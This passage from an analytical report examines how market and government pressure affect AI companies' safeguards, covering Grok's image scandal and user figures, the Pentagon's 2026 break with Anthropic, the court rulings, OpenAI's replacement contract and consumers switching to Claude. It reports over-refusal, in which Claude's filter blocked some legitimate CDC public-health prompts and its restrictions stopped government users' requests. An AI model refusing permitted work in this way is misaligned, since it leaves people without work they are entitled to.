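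Social Media Today links the decline to X's decision to restrict some Grok functions to paying users. That can be only part of the explanation, because Grok's separate app stayed looser than its public account, which gave users who wanted such pictures a reason to download it. Others may have left in disgust, because the novelty wore off, or because a rival had released something better. If users left because Grok had become stricter, that would be evidence of demand for permissiveness, which could encourage a race among companies. If they left because of the pictures, it would be evidence against that demand. Download totals don't show why users left.

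Subscription figures are also hard to interpret. SpaceX reported about 117 million monthly Grok users and about 6.3 million paying subscribers to X and xAI in the filing for its stock market listing, according to Social Media Today. About 4.4 million subscribers paid for X Premium or Premium+, which bundle Grok with features of the social network, and 1.9 million paid for a version of SuperGrok, the chatbot's own subscription. A Premium subscriber may have wanted the blue checkmark, the image tool or both. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew by $365 million in 2025, but nearly all of that year came before the scandal, and a single count from 2026 can't show whether subscriptions rose or fell afterward.

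Grok's connection to X also complicates its user figures. Social Media Today divided Grok's 117 million users by X's 550 million and concluded that about 21% of X's users use Grok. That is correct only if every Grok user also uses X, but Apptopia found that Grok was mostly building an independent user base.

Grok had paying customers well before most people heard about the images. According to Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year*, it earned about $79 million on phones, after app store fees, in its first 12 months of charging, almost exactly what ChatGPT earned in its own first year. Some of those customers surely came for the companions or "Spicy" mode, but others will have paid for a capable model they saw whenever they used X.

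### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up

The best-documented reaction to a strict company concerns weapons and surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the events from mostly undisputed evidence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

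Anthropic's rules for the military were already looser than its rules for everyone else. They allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For instance, an official may lawfully read a citizen's public posts, and AI could let that official read and cross-reference everyone's.

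Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

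Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### The retaliation and the two rulings

Within hours, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cancelled or suspended their use of Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what might happen to them if they stayed, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood, could reduce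 its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The judge wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the broader measures were "illegal and baseless". The judge cited an email from 4 March, the day after the designation, in which a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic about the contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

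On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, partly because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

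The label still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

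### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI first sided with Anthropic and then took its place. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 26 February that the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Employees at rival labs signed open letters supporting Anthropic. On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified systems.

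OpenAI later published some of the contract's wording, which Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* summarises. The contract bars OpenAI's systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and from "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. These limits sound like Anthropic's but give the Pentagon more freedom, because the first would change if the policy on human control changed, and the second appears to permit monitoring under some constraint. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge. Altman soon described the deal as "rushed" and said OpenAI had reopened it to strengthen its protections, according to Roya News' *ChatGPT Alternative Claude Soars in Downloads Amid Major Boycott*.

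The Pentagon also had contracts with Google and xAI. Fortune (2026) wrote on 27 February that Anthropic was the only one of the four companies still not supplying its technology to a new internal military network. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Google and xAI presumably faced the same demand as Anthropic.

Hegseth's remark about other vendors describes a way standards can fall that the hypothetical game between companies A and B left out. A large buyer can use the existence of more permissive suppliers to press a strict one, even if those suppliers never changed their own rules. The pressure partly worked, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. But it began with the customer, and Anthropic accepted losing the contract to keep its last two restrictions.

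### Claude's gains and how long they lasted

Consumers reacted within a day. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026), and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Appfigures estimated that Americans downloaded Claude about 149,000 times and ChatGPT about 124,000 times on 2 March (AI News Hub, *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*, 2026).

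The most quoted figure, from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, is a 295% one-day rise in US deletions of ChatGPT on a Saturday (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). That is almost four times as many deletions as the day before, but it could still be a small share of users. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 deleted the app on an ordinary day (an invented rate), about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday.

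Deletions of ChatGPT were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). ChatGPT also had more users than a year earlier, which may explain part of the increase, especially in April. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that downloads rose too, by 8% from February to March, the month of the boycott.

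Claude's gain lasted at least two months. Its share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps was about 4% in February and 10% in March, and Apptopia put it at 13.1% in the United States in April. Grok's downloads, by contrast, had more than halved by then.

The dispute does not explain all of the growth, because something else was already attracting people to Claude before Hegseth set his deadline. Claude's share of American users was about 1.5% in January and had more than doubled by February, although the break with the Pentagon affected only the last day or two of that month. An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*) that Claude was number 42 in Apple's store on 8 February and had been in the top ten almost every day since.

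ChatGPT had also begun losing share earlier, and March was its fourth consecutive month of decline. According to Apptopia, its American share fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, a loss of 7.2 points, while Claude's rose by 11.6. Even if every point ChatGPT lost had gone to Claude, more than a third of Claude's gain would have come from elsewhere.

### Permitted uses and content safeguards

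The dispute was about what a customer may do with Claude, so it is limited evidence about content safeguards. The court noted that Anthropic's military terms were purely contractual, because the company could neither see how the Pentagon used its models nor enforce the terms by technical means. The Claude app did not change when the talks collapsed, and it refused the same requests as before.

Some people who switched to Claude opposed autonomous weapons or surveillance, some disliked President Trump, who had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and some had just heard of Claude for the first time. They were therefore not choosing a chatbot because it refuses more. Anthropic bans erotic chat, and its models had refused many requests to criticise governments, but there is no sign that either fact influenced the protesters who left ChatGPT that weekend.

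The episode does show that many consumers will change chatbots over a company's principles when the conflict gets heavy news coverage. The school system in the invented game left its supplier for a similar reason. Few disagreements about content filters get that much coverage. Switching between free apps also takes little effort, so the reaction is weaker evidence of strong feeling than a cancelled business contract would be.

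### What business and government buyers chose

In the procurement decisions with the clearest public record, the buyer counted restrictions against the supplier. But the Pentagon had not always treated Anthropic's restrictions as a risk. The company's two bans were in force while a Pentagon agency spent 18 months vetting it, including a close review of its security, and then cleared it for top-secret work.

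Over-refusal also caused friction. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A filter that can't separate a public health laboratory's requests from a would-be poisoner's may well block both. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's mission, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. For a buyer like this, a safeguard that fits its work is better than a strict or permissive one.

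The government seems to have given more weight to what Anthropic's models could do than to its own warnings about the company. While the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court, other officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. According to news reports the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. An agency that truly feared sabotage by Anthropic would probably not have wanted the company's most powerful model.

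Officials seem to have kept using Grok after the image scandal, at least at first, since xAI was apparently supplying the new military network by late February. They may have considered the scandal irrelevant because staff on an internal network would not be using Grok to reply to strangers' photographs on X. Still, xAI remained a supplier while under investigation on several continents for weak safeguards, even though another company with strict contract terms lost its place.

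Most private buyers in this record were worried about the government. Trade associations told the court that their members feared being treated as Anthropic was, without any findings or process. That fear could weaken safeguards even without pressure from permissive rivals, since a company that saw Anthropic lose its government business might leave similar restrictions out of its next contract.

There is no public record of any of these buyers choosing or rejecting a supplier over sexual images, erotica or the protection of teenagers. Such decisions may be common but unreported, since companies seldom publish their reasons for buying software, and a school district that rejected Grok because of its AI companions would have no reason to announce it.

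### Do users expect the same everywhere?

There is no good evidence that one permissive chatbot makes people demand the same from other chatbots. Showing this would require a survey of ChatGPT or Gemini users before and after Grok's image tool appeared, or many complaints and cancellations from people who named Grok as the reason.

In the nearest example, the users who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o were comparing ChatGPT with an earlier version of it, not with Grok. People may react more strongly to losing something familiar than to a rival offering something new. If so, a company's first decision to loosen its safeguards would be hard to reverse, whatever its competitors do.

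Low awareness of Grok also works against the idea, because people can't expect ChatGPT to match a product they don't know. But awareness among average adults may matter less, because demand for adult content comes from a smaller, more motivated group whose members probably know what each chatbot will write. They can use Grok for adult content and ChatGPT for everything else, at no cost if both are free. OpenAI would then lose some of their time but keep them as customers.
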